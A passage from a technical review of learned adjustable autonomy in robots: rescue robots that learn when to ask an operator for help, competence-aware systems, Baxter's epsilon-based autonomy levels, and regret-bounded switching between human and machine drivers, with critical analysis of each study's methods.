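| 10 | 544 | 129 | 516 | 0.5 | 17.8 | 88% |
| 15 | 944 | 184 | 916 | 6.2 | 28.4 | 89% |
| 20 | 1,184 | 195 | 1,405 | 9.5 | 55.1 | 88% |

These are averages over the students. In semi-autonomous mode, every team covered its whole scene and found every victim. Semi-autonomous teams were also much faster. At each team size, their slowest trial beat the fastest teleoperated one, though by only six seconds with five robots. In linear fits, each added robot increased the time by about 6.7 seconds in semi-autonomous mode and 73.2 seconds in teleoperation.

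The difference in victims found was much smaller. Students who teleoperated the robots found 97% or 98% of the victims on average, so with 20 robots and 37 victims they missed about one.

The collision figures favour the controller partly because its training penalised collisions, while nobody asked the students to avoid obstacles. Hong and colleagues expect that students told to be careful would have hit fewer things and taken longer. They don't report who was driving when the semi-autonomous teams had collisions, some of which may have followed a handoff. With five robots, the average of 0.3 collisions and the maximum of 7 imply that all seven happened in one student's trial and the other 20 students had none.

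Students also preferred the semi-autonomous mode. On a five-point scale, they rated their stress at 1.9, against 3.1 for teleoperation, and their overall experience at 4.1, against 3.1. Teleoperation scored higher on whether students could picture the layout of the scene (4.5 against 3.9). This matters for handoffs because a person answering an alert may first have to work out where the robot is, which someone who has been driving it already roughly knows. The questionnaire did not cover whether the requests for help were useful or well timed.

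### Where the time saving comes from

In teleoperation, only one robot moves at a time. The average time works out to 64, 52, 61 and 70 seconds per robot for the four team sizes, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots. In semi-autonomous mode, the robots move at the same time. If they drove as well as a person, 20 robots could finish in about a twentieth of the teleoperation time, but they took about a seventh. Five robots could search up to five times as fast, and they were 3.2 times as fast. Parallel driving could therefore account for the entire saving, even if the policy for requesting help were poor.

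Besides parallel driving, semi-autonomous mode included software that classified the terrain, chose where to explore, looked for victims in the camera images and alerted the operator to robots in trouble. Teleoperation had none of these functions. The experiment therefore compares teleoperation with a whole system that includes the learned decision to ask for help.

The scenes were also larger for larger teams. The area per robot stayed between 54 and 63 square metres, so the 6.7 seconds is the extra time from adding one robot and roughly 60 square metres to search. A rescue service can't use it to work out how much sooner 15 robots would finish searching a particular building than ten.

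Keeping each robot's share of ground steady is still a reasonable way to test the operator. The average time nearly doubled, from 101 seconds with five robots to 195 with 20, although robots that never needed anything from the operator or each other should take about the same time in either team. Hong and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger scenes. Stuck robots may also have had to wait while the operator helped others, a delay that a good request policy should limit. But a search ends only when the last robot finishes, and the slowest of 20 robots is likely to be slower than the slowest of five even if none of them waits. Recording how long each request went unanswered would help to separate these explanations.

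### How much the robots relied on the operator

The times put an upper limit on how much help the robots received. The operator can drive only one robot at a time, so even driving nonstop for all 195 seconds would have given each of the 20 robots an average of less than ten seconds. The same students spent about 70 seconds per robot when teleoperating. The robots must therefore have done most of their own driving, which is an achievement in scenes this cluttered.

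It also makes the quality of the requests harder to judge. If the robots rarely got into trouble, a crude rule for calling the operator might have worked as well as the learned one. The learned requests were important if the robots often got into trouble and recovered quickly because they asked promptly. Complete coverage in 195 seconds is consistent with either possibility, and Hong and colleagues do not report how many requests the robots made, how many were necessary or how often students took control without a request. The designers of the earlier drone system with graded requests did count how many the operators handled.

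The experiments measured "interaction effort", the share of the exploration time that the operator spends controlling robots. It was far lower in semi-autonomous mode and rose only slightly with team size. Much of the difference between modes was inevitable, because a teleoperated team makes progress only when the operator is driving. The measure also doesn't distinguish one long rescue from ten brief, pointless interruptions that take the same total time, and it leaves out the time spent watching the screen.

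Hong and colleagues' overall score for task performance combines ground covered, victims found and collisions, each relative to exploration time. One term in the score divides by the collision figure, so it is undefined for trials with no collisions. Several conditions included such trials, and the paper doesn't explain how it scored them or how it weighted the three parts. The separate figures for time, coverage and collisions are better evidence than the combined score.

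An experiment could isolate the decision to ask by keeping the driving software the same and changing only the requests. One group of operators could work with the learned requests, another with an alert whenever a robot has stood still for a set time, and a third with no requests. If the teams without requests also covered everything in about 195 seconds, the learned requests would have added nothing in these scenes. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier driving study that came closer to this design. It compared human drivers, a fully autonomous car, and a mixed system that transferred control between driver and car. Over 100 trials, the mixed system always reached its destination in about the time a human driver took, while the autonomous car was slower and sometimes failed to arrive.

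### The test against a robot that did not learn

Hong and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is more informative about learning. Thirteen people from the same student population used one robot and then a group of four in a highly cluttered scene of 96 square metres. The experiment compared the learning method with teleoperation and with an existing exploration method that also chose directions to explore but did not learn.

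| Control | Ground covered, one robot | Ground covered, four robots |
|---|---|---|
| MAXQ controller | 100% | 100% |
| Non-learning explorer | 24% | 61% |
| Teleoperation | 44% | 93% |

With one robot, the non-learning method covered only about 23 square metres. Its robots became trapped in corners and rubble piles, and Hong and colleagues say the MAXQ robots had learned to avoid this. This is the best evidence in the Toronto work that learning itself made a difference, but it supports only learned driving. A robot that stays out of corners has less reason to ask for help, and its coverage doesn't show how well it would judge when to ask if it did get trapped.

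Even for driving, some of the gap between 24% and 100% may be due to a lack of operator help rather than the absence of learning. Elsewhere in the paper, Hong and colleagues say the non-learning method let robots call an operator when they were stuck or needed help through rubble, but in this test they call it autonomous. If the robots ran without that option, a trapped robot had no way out. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the MAXQ robots could call for help in this test. They also give only one percentage per condition, with no measure of spread, so it is unclear how much the results varied between runs.

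The teleoperation result is also odd. A person driving one robot covered less than half the scene, while a person with four robots covered nearly all of it, even though they could drive only one at a time. The paper doesn't explain why, but perhaps students got the single robot stuck and had no spare.

### From the simulator to a disaster

The 2019 results come entirely from simulation. This was a reasonable choice because few laboratories could field 20 rescue robots or rebuild the same rubble for every participant, and earlier research had validated USARSim's models of robots and sensors. It is least clear whether the results would hold outside simulation for the two situations in which the robots ask for help. Real rubble can shift under a robot, so a position that looks like an ordinary corner may get worse while the robot waits for the operator. Software that finds victims by skin colour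 may also be less reliable when people are covered in dust or blankets. A controller that finds every simulated victim could face many more uncertain cases in a real building, and send many more requests.

The participants also differed from likely users. All 21 were young engineering students working without the fatigue or danger of a real rescue. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between experience with 3D video games and task performance, which suggests that gaming skill didn't drive the results.

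### Rescue exploration since 2019

Some later rescue research drops the operator and tries to automate the whole search, so the robots never have to decide whether to ask for help. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026), in *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, keep an operator who can guide the robots without taking over any of them. Their simulated team of drones and ground robots also uses hierarchical reinforcement learning. A large language model turns the operator's instruction into cues that help the team choose a strategy and divide up the roles. For instance, the operator might tell the robots that victims are likely to be near staircases.

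Ravanbakhsh and Moradi report victim rescue rates 20% to 30% higher and say that the robots adapt immediately to new spoken instructions. They criticise older hierarchical methods for relying on hand-designed hierarchies and fixed subgoals, and the Toronto task tree has both. Their system makes it easier for a person to guide the robots, but the person still has to notice when guidance is needed. Jiang and colleagues address that problem by comparing alert policies on the same exploring robot.

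## Robots that raise or lower their autonomy from a person's feedback

The designers of the Toronto rescue robots decided before training how much a necessary or an unnecessary help request was worth. A robot can also start with little autonomy and gain more in situations where the operator's reactions show that it can cope. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) do this by predicting when the operator will object and counting the operator's help as part of the effort a job takes. In *A Learning-based Autonomy Framework for Human-robot Collaboration*, Rabby, Karimoddini and colleagues (2022) keep a running score of a robot's mistakes and raise its autonomy as the score falls.

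### Four levels of autonomy

Basich and colleagues call their design a competence-aware system. One of their test cases is a simulated robot that delivers packages on a campus and has to get past crosswalks and doors. It can carry out each action at one of four levels:

| Level | What the operator does | Signals the robot can receive | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action, by hand or by teleoperation | None | The operator determines the next state |
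| Verified | Answers a request before the robot acts | Approval or disapproval | The robot acts after an approval and stays put after a disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches, ready to take over | Override or nothing | The robot acts unless the operator takes over |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None | The robot acts alone |

The robot plans with three models. The domain model is an MDP in which every action has a cost, and the robot tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The autonomy model includes an autonomy profile, which lists the levels the robot may use for each action in each state. At first, the delivery robot must use one of the two lowest levels at every crosswalk and door but may travel unsupervised elsewhere. A profile can also include permanent limits, such as a legal ban on self-driving in school zones.

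The feedback model estimates how likely each signal is for a given state, action and level. The robot learns these probabilities from past signals, which serve as labels, as in supervised learning. It also learns where the operator tends to take it after an override. At the supervised level, the chance of ending up in state s′ is:

P(s′) = P(no override) × P(s′ if the robot acts) + P(override) × P(s′ if the operator acts)

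The state also includes the level the robot used last, because an operator who is already watching may react differently from one who has just turned away from other work. Designers may also want to add a small penalty for switching levels.

### Planning with the price of help

The robot's plan pairs every action with an autonomy level. The cost of each pair combines the cost of the action, the cost of working at that level (such as waiting for a remote operator to answer) and the cost to the operator.

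In a longer account of the method, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, give figures for a simulated car. Manual control costs the operator 10, a request for approval costs 2, and supervision costs 1. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. Let p be the chance that the operator objects, and suppose that the operator drives after a refusal, for another 10. Leaving out the cost of the manoeuvre itself, the expected costs are:

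- manual control: 10
- verified: 2 + 13p
- supervised: 1 + 10p

If the operator objects half the time, these come to 10, 8.5 and 6. Supervision always has a lower total than asking for approval, and manual control has the lowest only when p is above 0.9. Unsupervised driving adds zero, so only the autonomy profile stops the car from choosing it everywhere.

The calculation also shows why the car tends to stop using the two middle levels. The simulated operators follow fixed rules with a little noise, so p is close to either 0 or 1 once the car can predict them. The operator should drive when p is close to 1, and the car should drive unsupervised when p is close to 0 and it has permission. Basich and colleagues confirm that in these tests, neither middle level was ever the best choice for a car that knew the operator's rules. The middle levels serve as a trial period in which the car collects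 feedback, and the final policy switches directly between person and machine. If an operator's reactions were less predictable, supervision might remain the best level permanently.

Choosing actions and levels together also lets the robot avoid situations where it would need help. As the simulated car learned to drive on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, it changed its routes to avoid downtown and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have led to frequent interventions. A policy that only decides who should drive at the next junction cannot save the operator's time by changing the route.

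### How the robot earns a higher level

A robot can't learn how the operator reacts to a level of autonomy without trying that level, which may be dangerous. Basich and colleagues use gated exploration, in which the robot considers levels next to those already in its profile, favours the ones with a lower expected cost, and asks the operator for permission before adding a new one. If the operator would allow every level in the starting profile, the robot never uses a level that the operator would forbid.

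Basich and colleagues define a robot's competence as the most efficient autonomy level it could use if it knew the operator's reactions perfectly. Competence therefore depends on the operator as well as the robot. A capable robot with a nervous operator has low competence, because constant overrides make its autonomy inefficient. They call the robot level-optimal when it works at its competence in every state.

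Basich and colleagues prove that the robot becomes level-optimal in the limit, whatever its first guesses about the feedback, under these conditions:

- The operator nearly always gives the same signal in the same situation.
- The probabilities of the signals stay fixed and depend only on the present state, action and levels. The operator does not grow more trusting or more tired.
- Every combination of state and action keeps coming up.
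- The robot's estimates of the probabilities converge.
- The operator would permit every level on some path from the starting level to the best one. An operator who accepts unsupervised driving but never agrees to supervise would break this condition, because the robot moves up one level at a time.

The theorem gives no time limit. Its condition about states that keep coming up also conflicts with good planning, because a robot that learns to avoid awkward doors stops learning about them. Handing over control has a similar effect, because the lowest level in the table above produces no signals. A robot that always leaves heavy doors to the operator therefore gathers no evidence that it could open some of them.

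### The delivery robot and the car

The simulated delivery robot first made the same trip in every episode. The share of its actions at each level changed as follows:

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

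By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot used the best autonomy level in almost all the states its policy could reach. When each episode used a random trip, the robot needed about 450 episodes and 375 signals to do so in close to 100% of states across the whole campus. The feedback came from help the robot needed anyway, so nobody had to attend separate training sessions.

The simulated car had to pass an obstacle in its lane by driving into oncoming traffic. It requested approval before pulling out, but once in the other lane it could not safely stop and wait for an answer, so it relied on the operator to take over. The car reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 signals, most of them in the first 20 episodes, and eventually passed the obstacle unsupervised.

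Percentages over the whole state space make these systems look better than they are. In a later version of the campus, the robot scored about 93% before learning anything, because most places have no obstacle and it could already travel through them alone. The figures for states the robot reaches are more informative, as is the comparison in the 2022 driving tests with a car that planned without a model of its competence and relied on overrides. That car's operator kept intervening at a steady rate over 100 trips, while the competence-aware car needed fewer than 40 signals to lower its average cost on one fixed route.

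### When the robot cannot see what the operator sees

Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its state records only that a door is closed. If an operator approves every push door and rejects every pull door, the feedback looks random. The theorem still holds, but the best autonomy level for "a closed door" is a poor compromise between push doors and pull doors.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use this apparent randomness to find features missing from the robot's feedback model. The robot looks for situations it has met many times but where it still can't predict the operator's signal. It then searches its unused sensor data for a feature that separates the approvals from the disapprovals, retrains the feedback model with that feature, and keeps the feature if predictions on held-out data improve enough. On a single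 repeated trip, the ordinary system used the right level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited, and the version that could add features scored more than 40 percentage points higher. But it never found the missing crosswalk feature on that trip, because the route had only one crosswalk and the robot had no contrasting cases to learn from.

In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2021) tested the method over 200 episodes of random trips, with decoys among the features. In one building, for instance, door colour matched door size exactly. The robot added the four features that explained the operator's decisions, including the time of day, which stood in for pedestrian traffic it couldn't measure.

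They also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot first took the shortest path and needed help with a pull door. After adding door type to its state, it went through a push door but still tried a pull door further on, and the operator refused. It finally settled on a longer route with only push doors. This small demonstration shows on a physical robot that feedback about autonomy levels can also change the route.

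Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, extend a system that assumed a single, unchanging operator. They add each operator's condition and context such as the weather to the state, so the robot can plan around operators who are busy or whose help varies in quality. In a simulation where a drone photographs four sites and its operator is sometimes busy with other drones, the extended system reached 100% level-optimality, compared with 78% for the original.

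They also compared the two systems after giving both the correct levels in advance. The extended system scored lower on the mission itself (213 against 260), but it burdened the operator far less (24 against 144), so its score after subtracting that burden was higher (188 against 116). This result depends on the robot being able to observe whether the operator is busy.

### A robot arm that proposes before it acts

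Rabby and colleagues had Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, sort red, blue and white objects into three containers. For each object, Baxter proposed a container and the operator scored the proposal +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Baxter learned from the scores by Q-learning. It moved the object only after a positive score and otherwise proposed again.

A Q-learning robot usually has an exploration rate, ε, which is the probability that it tries a random action instead of the one with the highest Q-value. Designers commonly reduce ε on a fixed schedule. Rabby and colleagues tie it to the robot's mistakes, so that each correct proposal lowers ε and each wrong one raises it, and they use ε to set the level of autonomy:

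| Level | How Baxter chooses | Moves up when ε is | Moves down when ε is | After a correct proposal | After a wrong proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | At random | 0.75 or less | – | ε × 0.8 | ε × 1.02 |
| Middle | At random with probability ε, otherwise by highest Q-value | 0.35 or less | 0.85 or more | ε × 0.8 | ε × 1.02 |
| Highest | By highest Q-value | – | 0.45 or more | ε × 0.9 | ε × 1.2 |

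The gaps between the thresholds keep the robot from switching rapidly back and forth between levels. A robot that has just moved up at 0.75 does not drop back until ε reaches 0.85. The operator can lower the level at any time but can't raise it, so Baxter moves up only when ε meets the threshold for the higher level.

The experiment ran for 373 episodes over 930 minutes, in four phases:

- **Unchanged workspace (episodes 1–100).** Baxter started at the lowest level with no knowledge and reached the highest.
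- **Reset to the lowest level (101–193).** The operator's command put ε back to 1. Rewards dropped suddenly, then recovered as Baxter climbed again.
- **Reset to the middle level (194–285).** Rewards barely fell, and Baxter returned to the highest level faster than in the first two phases.
- **A new object (286–373).** Baxter trusted its existing Q-values, made a run of wrong proposals and dropped to the middle level. There it tried other containers, learned the right one and moved back up.

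The resets show that ε does not measure what Baxter has learned. As the algorithm is written, a reset changes ε and the autonomy level but leaves the Q-values alone. After the first reset, Baxter went back to guessing even though the right answers were still stored.

### What a promotion proves

Five correct proposals in a row take Baxter from the lowest level to the highest, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. Wrong proposals along the way have little effect, because one correct proposal offsets about eleven wrong ones.

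A robot that learns nothing would therefore also move up a level. With three containers, a random guess is right one time in three, and ε falls by about 5% per proposal on average. Rabby and colleagues prove that, with n actions, promotion from the lowest level is certain in the long run if a correct proposal lowers ε by more than n − 1 times as much as a wrong one raises it. But the robot always guesses at the lowest level, so this is the same condition that guarantees promotion for a robot that only guesses.

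Each mistake at the highest level raises ε by 20%, so a robot that was only guessing would soon drop to a lower level. The standard is still lenient, because Baxter can stay at the highest level as long as more than about 63% of its proposals are correct. A long run of successes also delays any later demotion. Twenty correct proposals after reaching the highest level would lower ε to about 0.04, and Baxter would then have to make 14 mistakes in a row to raise ε above 0.45.

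### Scaling and shifting the rewards

Rabby and colleagues use two lemmas to argue that differences in how operators score proposals don't matter. One operator might score from −1 to +1 and another from −10 to +10, or an operator might give a few points just for trying.

The scaling lemma is sound. If the operator multiplies every reward by a positive number c, every Q-value is also multiplied by c, so the best action does not change.

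The shifting lemma covers adding a constant c to every reward. The proof concludes that every Q-value then rises by c. This is a slip, because the Q-value includes future rewards, and each of those rises too:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 5 when the discount factor γ is 0.8, as it is for Baxter. Every action gains the same amount, so the lemma's conclusion still holds. This requires γ to be below 1, although Rabby and colleagues' definition also allows γ = 1.

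The conclusion can fail if the task ends at a goal, as episodes do in their framework. For example, a right proposal might earn +1 and end the episode, while a wrong one earns −1 and leaves the object waiting. The best policy is then to make the right proposal. If 2 is added to both rewards, a right proposal earns 3 and a wrong one earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, making wrong proposals forever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5, so the best policy is never to finish. In this example, adding any constant above 1.5 has the same effect. Adding a constant to every reward is safe only if the task goes on forever or lasts equally long whatever the robot does.

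The autonomy levels are even more fragile, because the algorithm uses the sign of the reward to update ε and to decide whether Baxter may move the object. If the operator adds 2 to every score, a wrong proposal earns +1, so ε falls and Baxter puts the object in the wrong container. If the operator subtracts 2, even correct proposals earn −1, and Baxter never moves anything. The signs stay correct only if the shift is between −1 and 1. Scaling by a positive number is also harmless here, since it doesn't change the signs.

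### The price of help and the record of mistakes

The two systems would treat the same track record differently. Suppose a sorting robot puts 3% of objects in the wrong container, and having a person check a placement costs 1. If a misplaced object costs 5 to fix, an unchecked placement costs 0.15 on average, so the robot should work alone. If a misplaced object ruins a shipment and costs 100, an unchecked placement costs 3 on average, so the check is worthwhile. A competence-aware system can take these costs into account, whereas Baxter's ε would be the same in both jobs.

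ε is also a single number for the whole job, so successes with familiar objects offset mistakes with an unfamiliar one. A competence-aware system sets a level for each action in each state, and the same robot can open light doors alone while it leaves heavy ones to a person. In return, it needs a reliable model of its surroundings and a list of costs. Baxter needs only a score and a few thresholds.

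"Autonomy" also means something different in each system. Baxter's operator scores every proposal at every level, so in Basich and colleagues' terms Baxter always works at the verified level. Moving up a level changes how Baxter chooses. The operator's work falls only because better choices mean fewer proposals per object, from an average of three when Baxter guesses to one when it knows the answer. The delivery robot, by contrast, eventually performed seven of every eight actions with nobody watching.

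Constant scoring does help a robot detect changes. When the new object appeared, Baxter detected the change because the operator was still responding to every proposal. The delivery robot receives no signals when it works unsupervised, so if the university replaced a light door with a heavy one that looked the same, the robot's feedback model would have no new evidence of the change.

### If the operator is wrong

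Both methods treat the operator's feedback as the standard. Rabby and colleagues assume that the operator always scores correctly, and leave inconsistent scoring to future work. Basich and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the operator is consistent, which they tested with simulated operators in the 2022 driving study.

At a consistency of 0.8, the operator followed the rules 80% of the time and otherwise picked a signal at random. With two possible signals, half of the random picks are right by chance, so this operator was wrong about one time in ten. The car still achieved 100% level-optimality in the states it could reach, but it needed roughly twice as many signals as with more consistent operators. Another simulated operator, representing someone who did not yet understand the car, started at a consistency of 0.6, improved by 0.1 per trip, and was perfectly consistent by the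 fifth of 100 trips. The car learned about as fast with this operator as with the more consistent ones, but because the operator improved so quickly, the test gives little evidence of how the car would learn from someone who takes months to understand what it can do.

Random errors in a person's feedback are easier to handle than consistent ones, because they average out. Basich and colleagues also simulated a cautious operator who takes over on snowy nights, although the weather has no effect on the simulated car, and a rushed one who takes over when the car is waiting. After adding the relevant features, the car predicted both operators and reached 100% level-optimality, or close to it, in the states it visited. This counts as success under the definition of competence, even though the cautious operator has taught the car to hand over control when it could have driven safely, and the rushed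 one has made safe waiting seem worse than it is, because each override carries a penalty of 10. The main protection against the rushed operator is the car's own model, which assigns a very large penalty to a crash.

Real drivers seem to be at least this varied. Basich and colleagues correlated two safety drivers' overrides of a prototype self-driving car with 11 features the car tracked. Most of the correlations were weak (below 0.4 in absolute value). The strongest was −0.55 for one driver, but the correlation for the same feature and type of override was only −0.17 for the other. A model trained on one driver's feedback would probably predict the other's badly.

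A single scoring mistake affects Baxter more, because its learning rate is 0.8. Suppose the correct container has a Q-value of 1 and the operator penalises it by accident. Ignoring later objects, the new value is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6. A container Baxter has never tried for that object still has a value of 0, so Baxter proposes that one next. The operator can correct this with a few more scores. Accidentally approving a wrong proposal is worse, because Baxter moves the object immediately.

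Collecting more scores does not help if the operator is consistently mistaken. An operator who wrongly believes that blue objects belong in container 2 instead of container 1 will teach Baxter to put them in container 2. Every misplaced object earns +1 and lowers ε, so Baxter reaches its highest level of autonomy while still making the same mistake.

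## Learning to switch drivers with a bound on the cost of learning

Baxter could learn only from its operator's scores. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that depends less on the operator's opinion because it measures what happens when each party drives. The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the robot does while learning than it would with the best possible switching policy. The method can change driver at every step, whereas some other methods choose one controller for a whole attempt.

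### Choosing a driver, who then chooses an action

Balazadeh and colleagues model the problem as a two-layer MDP. In the first layer, the switching policy chooses the next driver based on the current state and who drove last. In the second, that driver chooses an action, and the environment determines the next state.

The model has two sets of probabilities. The first, p_d(a | s), is the chance that driver d takes action a in state s. The second, p(s′ | s, a), is the chance that this action leads to state s′, which doesn't depend on who is driving. A car turning left on ice is equally likely to skid whoever is driving, so a skid under the operator's control is also evidence about what would happen if the machine made the same turn. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that records only that the operator was chosen and the car skidded can't use the evidence this way.

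The objective is to minimise the expected total cost of a drive of L steps:

cost = Σ [ c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t−1}) ], summed over t = 1 to L

- **c_e**, the environment cost, covers what happens on the road, such as hitting something.
- **c_c**, the control cost, is a charge for every step that a given driver is in control. Raising it for the operator makes the system more autonomous.
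- **c_x**, the switching cost, is a charge for changing drivers, since taking over from a machine requires mental effort.

These costs grow with the time the operator spends driving, unlike the Toronto rewards, which were the same for a long rescue as for a short one. In one experiment, Balazadeh and colleagues set the cost at 0.2 for each step of operator control and 0.1 for each switch. Taking over for three steps and then handing back costs 0.8, including the two switches. If hitting a car costs 10, the takeover is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 8 percentage points.

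The switching cost also determines who should drive on an easy stretch of road between two difficult ones. Suppose both drivers are equally good on the easy stretch. Handing over to the machine and back costs 0.2, and keeping the operator costs 0.2 per step, so the machine should drive if the stretch is longer than one step. If each switch cost 0.5 instead, the operator should keep driving through any easy stretch shorter than five steps. The switching policy therefore needs to know who drove last.

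Small changes to these charges can greatly change how much a person drives. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar trade-off in supervising AI agents. When they raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its usual value, the share of time under human control fell from 76% to 14% in runs that began with the AI in charge. Higher switching costs made the learned policy leave whichever party had started in control.

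### Planning with optimistic estimates

If all the probabilities were known, a computer could find the best switching policy by working backwards from the last step of the drive. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), used this calculation and learned only the human's behaviour. The 2022 algorithm, UCRL2-MC, learns the behaviour of every driver and the environment's transitions. It repeats four steps for each drive:

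1. **Estimate.** It counts how often each driver took each action in each state, and how often each action led to each next state. Dividing by the number of visits gives estimated probabilities.
2. **Set bounds.** Around each estimate, it draws a confidence set, the range of probabilities that are still plausible given the data. The width of the range shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits.
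3. **Plan.** It finds the switching policy with the lowest expected cost, using the most favourable probabilities in each confidence set.
4. **Drive and update.** It follows that policy for one drive, with the real drivers choosing the actions, and adds the results to its counts.

The optimism in the third step makes the algorithm try drivers it knows little about. Suppose that in some state, steering left leads to clear road (cost 0), going straight leads to a stone (cost 4), and steering right leads to a parked car (cost 10). The operator has gone left 50% of the time, straight 30% and right 20%, for an average cost of 3.2. The planner can move probability from the worst outcomes to the best one. With the sizes used in the driving simulation below and 90% confidence, the published formula lets it move a probability of 0.31 after 1,000 drives and 400 visits to this state, which reduces the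 operator's optimistic cost to about 0.75.

If the machine's optimistic cost is 1.5, the planner chooses the operator. After 20,000 drives and 4,000 visits, the planner may move only 0.11. If the operator's habits have not changed, the operator's optimistic cost has risen to about 2.1, so the planner chooses the machine. The operator was a poor choice all along, but the algorithm could learn this only by letting the operator drive.

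### What a regret bound guarantees

Regret measures the loss from this exploration. For each drive, it is the expected cost under the current switching policy minus the expected cost under the best possible policy, and total regret is the sum over all drives. A policy that never improves loses about as much on the ten-thousandth drive as on the first, so its total regret grows linearly. If total regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of drives, the average loss per drive approaches zero.

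With probability at least 1 − δ, Balazadeh and colleagues' algorithm has a total regret after T steps of at most:

R(T) ≤ ρ₁ L √( |A| |S| |D| T log(|S| |D| T / δ) ) + ρ₂ L |S| √( |A| T log(|S| |A| T / δ) )

Here |S|, |A| and |D| are the numbers of states, actions and drivers, L is the length of a drive, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are constants. Apart from the logarithms, the bound grows with the square root of T. If regret grew at exactly this rate and was 100 after 100 drives, it would be 1,000 after 10,000 drives, and the average regret per drive would fall from 1 to 0.1.

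Regret is measured against the best way of switching between the available drivers, so if neither can handle ice, the algorithm can have zero regret and still crash. Like Basich and colleagues' theorem, the proof doesn't cover an operator who gradually tires, unless fatigue is part of the state. It does cover an operator who drives worse immediately after taking over, as long as the algorithm keeps separate estimates for that moment.

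Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that a regret bound also doesn't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, and that an algorithm with low regret may keep making severe mistakes forever, at ever longer intervals. A car that loses 1,000 in one early crash has the same regret as one that loses 1 on each of 1,000 drives. Early crashes are a particular concern here because an optimistic planner is designed to choose drivers it has little data on.

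Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most regret guarantees assume the learner can recover from every mistake. They drop this assumption and let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They show that, in general, such a learner must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) achieves this with a learner that acts alone in states close to ones the mentor has already advised on and asks for help elsewhere. This reverses the optimistic approach, because the machine treats unfamiliarity as a reason not to act alone.

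Other recent bounds apply to different forms of switching. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) covers a learner that hands control to an expert partway through an episode and does not take it back. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) covers switching among N controllers with a minimum time between switches. The regret grows with √(T log N).

### Driving through simulated traffic

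Balazadeh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated three-lane road made of cells. The car moves forward one row per step, and the driver can steer left, go straight or steer right. Each drive lasts ten steps. The type of each cell is random and depends on the traffic level, which rarely changes during a drive:

| Traffic | Road (cost 0) | Grass (cost 2) | Stone (cost 4) | Car (cost 10) |
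|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Light | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Heavy | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The switching policy takes as input the traffic level, the type of the current cell and the types of the three cells the car could enter next, which makes about 1,875 states. The other cars don't move.

The human driver is simulated. It guesses the cost of each of the three cells ahead, with a random error of standard deviation 2, and steers to the one with the lowest guess. Given a choice of two cells, it would pick grass over clear road about 24% of the time and stone over clear road about 8% of the time, but a car over clear road only about once in 5,000 choices. It therefore sometimes incurs small costs but almost always avoids large ones. Balazadeh and colleagues trained the machine driver on drives that began with no traffic, deliberately creating a distribution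 shift. As a result, the machine is close to optimal on an empty road but worse than the human among cars.

In example drives after about 3,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC had learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and switch to the human as traffic increased. When human control and switching carried no penalty, the human drove more often in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 drives, UCRL2-MC's regret grew sublinearly and was similar to that of UCRL2, the general-purpose algorithm it builds on. Regret grew linearly when either the human or the machine drove alone.

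These baselines leave out the most obvious competitor, a fixed rule that gives the human control whenever there is traffic. A designer could easily write that rule because the traffic level is part of the state. The simulation shows that the algorithm can learn which driver is better where, which is useful when the designer doesn't know, but it doesn't measure how much better the learned policy is than a sensible guess.

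The simulation is also much better evidence of learning speed than the theorem. The proof scales costs to at most 1 per step, so total regret over 200,000 steps can't exceed 200,000. With the constants from the proof (13 and 12) and 90% confidence, the bound is about 870 million. The bound would stay above the worst possible regret until the car had made roughly 660 billion drives. The theorem shows that the algorithm eventually learns, but doesn't usefully limit the regret in an experiment of this size.

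The simulated human also takes over instantly. It can neither refuse control nor seize it, so this is a robot-initiative system in the sense used earlier. Balazadeh and colleagues say that a practical system might need to model reaction times and let the operator switch control, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

### Sharing what the road teaches

A car manufacturer may want a separate switching policy for each customer, because people drive differently. The road responds to steering the same way for all of them, so the cars can pool their estimates of the environment's transitions while each car keeps separate estimates of its own driver.

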